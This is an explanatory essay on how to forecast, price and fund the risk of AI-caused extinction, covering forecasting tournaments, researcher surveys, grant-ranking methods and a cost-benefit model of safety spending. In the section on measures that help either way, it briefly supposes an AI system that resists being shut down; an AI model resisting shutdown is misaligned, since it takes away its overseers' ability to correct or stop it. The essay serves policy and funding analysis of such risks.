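Forecasters often use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened. A person who gives 90% to an event that occurs scores about −0.1, and one who gives it 10% scores about −2.3. Higher scores are better, and over many questions forecasters do best by stating the true probability.

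Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer separate sets of yes-or-no questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G's estimate for a one-in-a-million disaster is 10,000 times too high. F is therefore the better forecaster. To calculate how long it would take to see this in their scores, let ε be G's floor of 0.01.

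1. The floor changes G's answers only when the true probability is below ε, which is the case for a fraction ε of the questions.
2. On those questions, F's average advantage is also only on the order of ε.
3. Across all questions, F's average advantage is therefore on the order of ε × ε = ε², or 0.0001.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. The average of N scores therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N).
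5. F's advantage stands out only when √(0.1/N) is well below ε². This requires N to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million questions when ε is 0.01.

With ten million questions, luck typically has as large an effect as F's advantage. With a hundred million, the effect of luck is about a third as large as that advantage, and F will very probably score better. The Brier score, another common measure, uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome. It makes F's overall advantage even smaller, on the order of ε³, and raises the number of questions required to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

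The figure of a hundred million questions assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would mostly cancel out, because their scores would be identical on 99% of questions. The number needed would then fall to the order of 1/ε², or roughly a hundred thousand with the constants included. A real contest could give both the same questions, so the original figure overstates the difficulty. But the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, and most were not about rare events.

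The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster does best to report a number near the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. They get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%, even though they think the risk is probably a hundred times smaller. The average is the right number for an expected-value calculation, so this objection is weaker than it looks. But a minister who hears "1%" may not realise that nearly all of it comes from a scenario the forecaster considers unlikely.

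Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the people who make these forecasts are unusually worried to begin with. Researchers often enter AI because they expect it to change the world, and forecasting as a hobby overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19%), so those who finished may have been unusual in other ways. These differences could explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, but they don't show which group was more accurate. People may join a movement because they already find its arguments convincing.

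### The case for giving a number anyway

People who work in forecasting have replied that officials act on predictions whether or not anyone attaches a number to them. Without numbers, they rely on phrases like "unlikely" or "a serious risk", which readers interpret in very different ways. In late January 2022, for example, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the combined estimate for an invasion before 2023 was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. A government following these estimates could see the danger growing, which was hard to tell from conflicting press commentary.

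Putting a number on the risk doesn't always clear up the confusion. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that is about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call techno-optimistic.

Probabilities can also help people work out in advance what would change their minds. Suppose Anna puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out a whole country within ten years at 1%. Ben puts them at 10% and 80%. If the blackout happens, Anna's estimate of extinction can rise at most a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand, because the rules of probability cap her new estimate at the original divided by the chance she gave the blackout. Ben's can rise to at most 12.5%. The blackout should shake Anna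 far more than Ben, and someone who had recorded all four numbers could use them to hold her to account.

This is a good argument for asking forecasters for probabilities, but it doesn't make any particular probability reliable. The Ukraine question was settled within weeks, and forecasters had troop movements, diplomatic statements and earlier invasions to go on. Forecasters of extinction from AI get much less new evidence between forecasts, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to check their predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events. They claim only that nobody has yet estimated the probability of extinction from AI well enough to justify basing public policy on it.

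This claim doesn't fully support their own policy advice. They say that governments should refuse to restrict AI development, partly because restrictions would probably *increase* existential risk. A reader objected in a comment beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader accepted that good policies should be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, but thought that they should also be worthwhile if it is high.

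Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That principle is about how governments should act when they don't know the odds, and it doesn't make low estimates any better supported than high ones. Someone who thinks the burden should fall on companies building dangerous technology will start from the opposite default.

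### The 2025 accuracy check

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, so the institute could compare the groups' short-term forecasts with events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions concerned standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

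| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but this does not show that they were right to worry more, because they may simply have expected faster technological progress of every kind. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

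Neither group's individual forecasters beat two crude rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many forecasts was considerably better than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule of extending the trend.

The most important result for the dispute over 2100 was that participants who had been more accurate in the short term were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. The correlations were all close to zero, so a policymaker can't use the 38 answers to choose between 3% and 0.38%. With so few questions over so short a period, this is weak evidence that accuracy and worry are unrelated. More answers will come in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial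 general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

The check undermines one reason for complacency. Until 2025, someone could prefer the superforecasters' lower number because of their general record, as Narayanan and Kapoor did when they wrote that, if anyone relied on either group, it should be the superforecasters. But those forecasters gave the four AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, which weakens their authority on AI. This doesn't mean that their extinction estimate was too low, since a system can win a mathematics medal without being hard to control.

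### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to a summary of the institute's launch post. Panel members answer questions every month for three years. One-off surveys of AI researchers are sensitive to wording and to who chooses to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

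Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. It gave separate estimates for slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The conditional figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the others from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

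| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, with no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 5% for 2100 includes catastrophes that most people would survive, while the 3% from 2022 was for extinction alone, so the higher number doesn't show a rise in their estimate of the risk. The conditional estimates are more useful than the headline number because experts expect the risk over the longer periods to vary about fivefold with the speed of AI progress, which anyone can observe.

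The experts have continued to be too cautious on that point. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though the test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five. In spring 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

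If experts systematically underestimate progress, they should give the rapid scenario more weight. That would raise the probability for 2100 from 5% towards 10%, based on their own conditional estimates. But nobody has tested those estimates either, and all the evidence that experts are too cautious is about what AI can do, not how many people it might kill.

Panel members do change their minds about AI's general importance: over nine months, both experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts of its effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. Forecasters were more stubborn in 2022, but it is easier to revise a forecast in response to new products than to a stranger's persuasive comment. The wording of questions remains a problem. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its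 launch report after critics, including titotal, found an error in how it had presented a question that depended on predicting other people's judgements.

The last row of the table gives the median forecast of four leading AI models, from a newer experiment by the institute. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. Questions about extinction and mass death are very different from the traditional ones. The models have probably also learned from published human forecasts, so their estimates aren't an independent check on those forecasts.

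Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their 2024 essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the newer probabilities were "no more rigorous" than the old ones. Narayanan also advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable. This is consistent with his criticism, because most of the panel's questions are about developments that people will be able to observe. Such questions still need careful definitions. In 2024 Metaculus users put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which is a poor guide to whether AI can do people's jobs.

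One of the panel's questions was whether, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. They most often expected it to involve errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Harford argues that such questions are useful in general because smaller losses are visible and we may learn something about larger ones from them. A series of smaller losses would give forecasters a record to extrapolate from, although the terrorism example shows that even a good record can consist of events far smaller than extinction.

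### What a number can justify to a public body

Public bodies may soon need an answer to this question. The median panellist gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market.

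Even a correct forecast can't justify such a restriction on its own, because a government also needs to know how much the restriction would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that asteroids are simpler in this respect too. Without human action the asteroid would hit as predicted, so the effect of deflecting it is clear. AI has no such baseline, because people create the risk and companies already work on controlling their systems in order to sell them. When a panellist says 5%, it is unclear how much safety work and regulation they are already assuming. A government would need one estimate with the measure and one without, and the difference between them is even harder to defend than either estimate.

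The range of estimates can justify less drastic steps. A health ministry can require companies to report serious incidents, pay for tests of dangerous capabilities or keep staff who understand the technology without first choosing between 0.38% and 3%. These steps would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible, which is the standard Narayanan and Kapoor set, and they produce evidence that could later support or undermine stronger measures. How much a government should spend on them depends on both the probability and what it is willing to pay to save a life.

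People affected by a ban or a forced delay will want to be able to contest the basis for it, as the Dutch parents could contest an assessor's decision. If a test finds a model helping with a cyberattack, the developer can dispute the result, repeat the test or show that a safeguard now prevents the problem. It can do little to contest the median of several hundred people's judgements except point out that others disagree.

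## How does a funder rank a risk whose probability is disputed?

A funder who accepts one of these probabilities still has to decide what to fund first. Two large surveys of AI researchers show how much judgements about probability and priority can differ. Their results seem to conflict because the researchers were answering different questions.

### What researchers expect and what they worry about

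In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that each respondent answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause it, with or without a time limit, and 10% for the chance that it would happen because people could not control advanced AI.

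The median estimate was 5% among respondents asked about AI causing human extinction in general, and 10% among those asked about extinction through loss of control. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. But the groups' answers differed less than their medians did, since 47% of the first group and 51% of the second gave a chance of at least 10%. People like round numbers, so those four percentage points were enough to move the median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods notes that every respondent also estimated the chance of "extremely bad outcomes", with human extinction as the example, and that the answers were similar.

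In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4.3% of the people invited. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation.

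AI Impacts measured how likely researchers think an outcome is, while UCL measured which worry comes to mind first. Someone can believe they have a 5% chance of serious illness in the next ten years and still name the rent as their greatest worry. Neither survey measured how much good a person could do by working on the problem, which is what a funder most needs to know.

UCL's 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these five categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% gives an incomplete picture. Still, fears about advanced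 AI remain a minority however the answers are grouped, while nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

AI researchers can take a long-term risk seriously without giving it priority. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 54% called the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people really want very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In the group's next survey, from December 2024, the median answer to the general question about the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%. False information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 83% of respondents, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*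 reports that in a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, over four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, but 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years.

Setting a probability threshold does little to narrow a funder's choice of AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual, so a funder with a 10% threshold would have 18 top priorities. The catastrophes could also differ greatly in size, since the examples were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. US agencies value one life saved at roughly $10 million, which would make a million deaths a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss.

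### Two grants

An example with invented figures makes it easier to compare rules for choosing between unlike risks. A funder has $1 million and two proposals.

The *hospital grant* pays for independent checks on software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The software has been ranking some dangerously ill patients too low. In earlier trials, these checks prevented about 100 deaths per $1 million spent.

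The *control grant* pays for research on keeping very capable AI systems under human control. If AI would otherwise cause human extinction, the research has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it. For now, the funder counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today.

If *p* is the probability of extinction without the grant, the control grant saves an average of *p* × 1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 lives, or 8,000 × *p*. This is more than the hospital grant's 100 lives only if *p* is above 1.25%.

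| Source of the probability | *p* | Expected lives saved by the control grant | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | 30 | Hospital |
| Lower quartile of researchers, 2024 | 1% | 80 | Hospital |
| Median AI expert, 2022 | 3% | 240 | Control |
| Median researcher, 2023 (general question) | 5% | 400 | Control |
| Median researcher, 2024 | 10% | 800 | Control |
| Upper quartile of researchers, 2024 | 25% | 2,000 | Control |

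The 2024 quartiles come from Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The probabilities answer slightly different questions, and the researchers' figures include permanent disempowerment, which the table counts as killing everyone. With that simplification, the ranking reverses at a probability well within the range that informed people give.

A funder who can't choose a row can calculate expected value using the average of the estimates of *p*. If the funder thinks 1%, 10% and 25% are equally plausible, the average is 12%, and the control grant saves 960 expected lives. The highest estimate contributes most of that total, so funders who average will usually agree with people who are worried about the risk.

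The one-in-a-million figure matters as much as *p*, and neither survey covered it. If the research is a tenth as effective, the ranking flips at a *p* of 12.5% instead of 1.25%, and the hospital grant ranks higher even at the 2024 median. Two funders who agree on *p* could still choose different grants because one doubts that the research will work.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

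Many funders who want to do the most good compare problems before they compare grants. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, chose its causes by importance (how much harm the problem does), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how much progress extra money would buy). The careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised a version in which the three criteria multiply:

1. Importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
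2. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in the money spent on it.
3. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in that money from one extra dollar.

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. This is still expected value, but written so that a funder has to consider how much money a field already has.

Suppose the one-in-a-million estimate was right for 2025, when the funders in Manifund's table gave AI safety about $566 million. By 2026 the total was about $1.85 billion, 3.3 times as much. A common assumption is that each doubling of a field's money buys the same amount of progress, so an extra dollar achieves less as the field grows. On that assumption, the control grant would be 3.3 times less effective in 2026, and it would beat the hospital grant only if the probability of the risk were above about 4.1%, rather than 1.25%. At the AI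 experts' 3%, the better choice would have changed from the control grant to the hospital grant within a year, with no change in the estimated probability.

Neglectedness can also count against the hospital grant. If a health ministry would have paid for half of the checks anyway, the grant saves only 50 lives and the threshold halves.

A field's total funding is a crude guide, though. Even if AI safety has plenty of money overall, a particular piece of work can still go unfunded, as conservative groups that need independent donors have found. A funder can use the three criteria to decide where to look, but still has to judge each proposal.

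### Discounting weak estimates

The trials behind the hospital grant justify more confidence than the guesses behind the control grant, but the calculation so far has treated both numbers as equally reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability may call for different policies if one is better supported.

In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who later helped to found Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to discount unreliable estimates. A funder starts from what grants usually achieve and moves away from that only as far as the quality of the new estimate justifies. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted figure is their average, with each weighted by one divided by the square of its margin of error.

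Suppose the funder's grants usually save about 50 lives per $1 million, give or take 50. The estimate for the hospital grant is 100, give or take 10. The estimate's margin is one-fifth as wide, so the estimate gets 25 times the weight, and the adjusted figure is (50 + 25 × 100) ÷ 26, or about 98 lives per $1 million.

At a *p* of 10%, the estimate for the control grant is 800. If its margin of error is also 800, which is 16 times the margin for a usual grant, the funder's past experience gets 256 times the weight of the estimate. The adjusted figure is then (256 × 50 + 800) ÷ 257, or about 53, and the hospital grant now wins easily. The control grant would win only if its margin of error were below about 190, and no forecast of an AI catastrophe is nearly that precise.

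If the researchers promise 8,000 lives, give or take 8,000, the adjusted figure falls to just over 50, because the wider margin of error lowers it more than the larger estimate raises it. The adjustment therefore protects funders from applicants who inflate the stakes.

But the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. With a bell curve centred on 50, a grant that saves 800 lives is practically impossible, so the funder has nearly ruled out the control grant before reading the proposal. In philanthropy, a few projects may do far more good than the rest, as developing a vaccine can, and a funder who expects this will discount large estimates much less. Past grants also come mostly from fields where results are easy to measure, so they may be a poor guide to research on a danger nobody has faced. Karnofsky himself later made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy.

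### Splitting the budget

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) describes another approach, used by Open Philanthropy. A worldview here is a set of beliefs about what matters and what counts as good evidence. One may favour proven help for people alive now, and another may favour reducing the chance of a catastrophe that could end humanity's future. Open Philanthropy decided to put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, instead of giving everything to the one with the highest expected value. Karnofsky thought splitting the money made most sense when there are strongly diminishing returns within each worldview.

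A $10 million budget shows what the split buys, if returns stay constant:

| Choice | Expected lives saved if *p* is 10% | Lives saved if *p* is zero |
|---|---|---|
| All to hospital grants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half to each | 4,500 | 500 |
| All to control grants | 8,000 | 0 |

The funder gives up 3,500 expected lives if the people worried about the risk are right, but still saves 500 people if there was never any danger. With diminishing returns, the funder would give up fewer expected lives, because the last few million given to either cause would achieve less than the first few million.

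Splitting the budget between worldviews leaves the two grants unranked and shifts the disagreement to the size of each share, which there is no agreed way to set. A funder who gives each worldview a share equal to its plausibility still has to estimate that plausibility. But people who could never agree on the risk's probability may agree on a 70–30 split, and each side can then choose its grants by its own standards. This doesn't help a foundation that has only one grant to make.

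### Measures that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government policy should be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, a standard that largely avoids the dispute over *p*. A funder who applied it would set *p* to zero. The hospital grant would still save 100 lives, but the control grant would save none, so the funder would reject it no matter how high anyone else's estimate was.

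The researchers could redesign their project to spend half of the money on methods that also catch faults in today's hospital software, and the other half on the original research. Suppose the first half saves 20 lives for certain. This mixed grant passes the test. Its expected benefit is 20 + 4,000 × *p* lives, so it beats the hospital grant when *p* is above 2%, compared with 1.25% for the control grant. At a *p* of 10%, it saves 420 expected lives, 380 fewer than the control grant's 800, but the researchers don't have to defend an estimate of *p*.

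A minister who has to persuade sceptical voters can reasonably accept that drawback, but a private donor has less reason to. If every funder followed the rule, nobody would fund work that is useful only if the danger is real, such as planning how to shut down an AI system that resists.

### Pascal's mugging

A more basic problem with expected value is that enormous stakes can outweigh any probability, however small. Nick Bostrom illustrated this in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue based on an idea by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives to the mugger keeping his word, the mugger can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

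Counting future generations has a similar effect on the control grant. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth if humanity survives long enough. With that number in place of eight billion, the control grant beats the hospital grant whenever *p* is above one in a hundred million. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the upper quartile's 25% then lead to the same decision, as would an invented figure above that threshold. Hospitals, schools and courts could not compete for money. It also becomes hard to choose which research to fund, because a tiny chance that a project will make things worse carries the same enormous weight.

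Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They think such reasoning strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

People who worry about AI reply that the disputed estimates are far larger than the tiny probability Pascal gives to the mugger's promise. The medians are 5% and 10%, and even 0.38% is about one in 260. The table of probabilities counts only people alive today, and the control grant still wins in four of its six rows, so the case for taking a 5% chance of everyone's death seriously doesn't depend on counting distant generations.

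This answer is good for the danger but weaker for the grant, because at a *p* of 10%, the chance that this particular $1 million prevents extinction is one in ten million. Defenders can reply that many worthwhile contributions, including a single vote, are also very unlikely to be decisive, and that the funder should judge the whole effort. If every million of the $1.85 billion in the 2026 total had the same effect, the chance that the money prevents extinction would be about one in 5,400, which is small but too large to count as a Pascal's mugging. The hospital checks are still different, because their small chances add up to a result that the funder can almost count on, whereas even the whole field of AI safety would most likely spend its money without preventing extinction. A funder may reasonably care about that difference, although expected value doesn't reflect it.

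Moderate probability estimates still need good evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would justify drastic steps, such as multiplying public spending many times over or stopping AI development. Moderate estimates are also more persuasive than extreme ones, so it matters more whether they have any basis.

### Who has to supply the evidence

The two grants cost money but don't restrict anyone. A law that delays or forbids an AI system does restrict people, and the dispute over it is more about who has the burden of proof than about how to calculate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. They add that *low* estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if people ever used them to argue for restrictions.

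Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn against setting the standard of proof too high. They agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but argue that a government that acts only on strong evidence will systematically neglect risks that are hard to study or not yet studied. They also point out that industries such as tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

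The historical cases support only part of this argument. By the mid-1960s researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry denied it. Much of the evidence about loss of control is missing, so a person who points that out isn't necessarily stalling. But the comparison does show a conflict of interest. AI companies hold much of the information about how their most capable systems behave. If regulators can't act without evidence and companies don't have to disclose it, the companies can influence how long regulators wait.

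Casper and colleagues therefore want early regulation to produce evidence. They list 15 goals for governments that would help people identify, study and debate AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence, so the two sides differ mainly over what governments should do until that evidence arrives.

The International AI Safety Report (2026), which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may impose rules that don't work and are hard to remove, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first.

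Grants are easier to reverse than laws, since a foundation that backs the wrong project can back a different one next year, so it makes sense to accept weaker evidence for a grant than for a ban. A funder can also buy better evidence before committing most of its money. Suppose a funder gives even odds that *p* is 0.25% or 10%. Each $1 million of control grants then saves either 20 or 800 expected lives, 410 on average, so without more information the whole budget should go to control grants. The funder could learn which value is right by paying $1 million for a perfect study. With a $10 million budget, the study isn't quite worth buying, because the funder saves 4,050 expected lives with it and 4,100 without. With $100 million, the figures are 44,550 and 41,000, so the study is clearly worthwhile.

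No real study could settle *p*, so real evidence is worth less than this. But its value still grows with the funder's budget, so governments and the largest donors have reason to pay for tests and monitoring that a small foundation can't justify. Governments, unlike donors, can also compel a developer to hand over its test results.

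## How much would ordinary cost-benefit analysis spend?

Governments have a standard method for deciding how much to pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, which they use for road safety and air pollution. The economist Charles Jones applies it to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He gives future generations no weight, so his argument doesn't rely on the enormous numbers of unborn people that make some expected-value arguments hard to accept. His result still depends on estimates of how likely an existential catastrophe is and how much the spending would reduce that risk.

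### The price of a small risk

The *value of a statistical life* is the value a government places on reducing risk by enough to save one life on average. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate it. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to be safer, or look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. US agencies mostly rely on wages. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 in wages to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they give up $10 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

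Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, compared with American GDP per person of about $85,000 a year. The spending would protect people for the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years, so a country could spread the cost over several years. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, the annual cost is 5–10% of income.

This is the most a country should pay, because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk. It also extrapolates far beyond the wage studies, which measure what people accept for risks of around 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger, and few people could pay $100,000 even if they wanted to.

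### From a price to a budget

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline, there is a single chance that everyone dies. The person should go on spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in chances of survival. Rearranged, this condition becomes:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

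Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so the left side is the ratio of that spending to consumption. On the right, η is effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 per person a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

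Jones then uses values he considers low, which give 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. In slides for a talk that July, he got the same 1.8% with an effectiveness ten times higher and a risk ten times lower. In both versions, he puts question marks beside the first two numbers.

The full model replaces the fixed η with a curve on which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over the decade, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people care about one future generation as large as the present population.

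Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations that drew them from wide ranges, including any risk from 0% to 2%. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP. The budget was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. The average isn't quite a recommendation, since a government has to choose one budget without knowing which inputs are right. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion as spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is almost 170 times what the private funders on Manifund's list expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

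### Where the budget falls to zero

The runs that end in zero matter because real forecasts of AI risk may belong with them. Jones's equation (6) sets the benefit of spending against its cost, and it shows how small the risk has to be before the first dollar isn't worth spending. With his other baseline values unchanged, the steps are:

1. At zero spending, the cost side of the equation equals 1.
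2. The benefit side is effectiveness × the share of the risk that money can remove × the risk × the value of life.
3. Effectiveness here is −10 × ln(1 − 0.5), or 6.93. The 10 is the number of years, and the 0.5 is the half of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate.
4. The removable share is 0.5.
5. The value of life is 180 years of consumption, less a quarter because a 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the danger arrives, and less 1% a year for the wait. This leaves about 122.
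6. The benefit side is therefore 6.93 × 0.5 × 122, or about 423, times the risk. It exceeds 1 only if the risk is above 1/423, or about 0.24%.

If the risk over the decade is below 0.24%, the right budget is zero. If the risk is about twice that, the right budget is 8.3% of GDP a year. Jones makes the same point less exactly, noting that a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending.

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 0.38% by 2100, but the equation needs the risk over ten years. Spread evenly over 78 years, 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade, which gives a budget of zero. Without that conversion, the budget would be 5.3% of GDP. The AI experts' 3% becomes 0.39% a decade, which gives a budget of 5.6% of GDP, or about $1.7 trillion a year for the United States. To choose between zero and 5.6%, a finance minister would have to take a side in a disagreement that months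 of argument barely narrowed.

Spreading the risk evenly over time is a guess. Someone who expects very capable AI within ten years would put most of the danger in this decade, while someone who expects it in 2070 would put almost none there. Forecasts may also account for future safety work, whereas Jones's figure is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety.

### Ten years of spending

The full model also seems to have a mismatch of units, which matters more than the choice of forecast. In the baseline, Americans spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $134,000 each, to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, so they would be paying about four times what the protection is worth.

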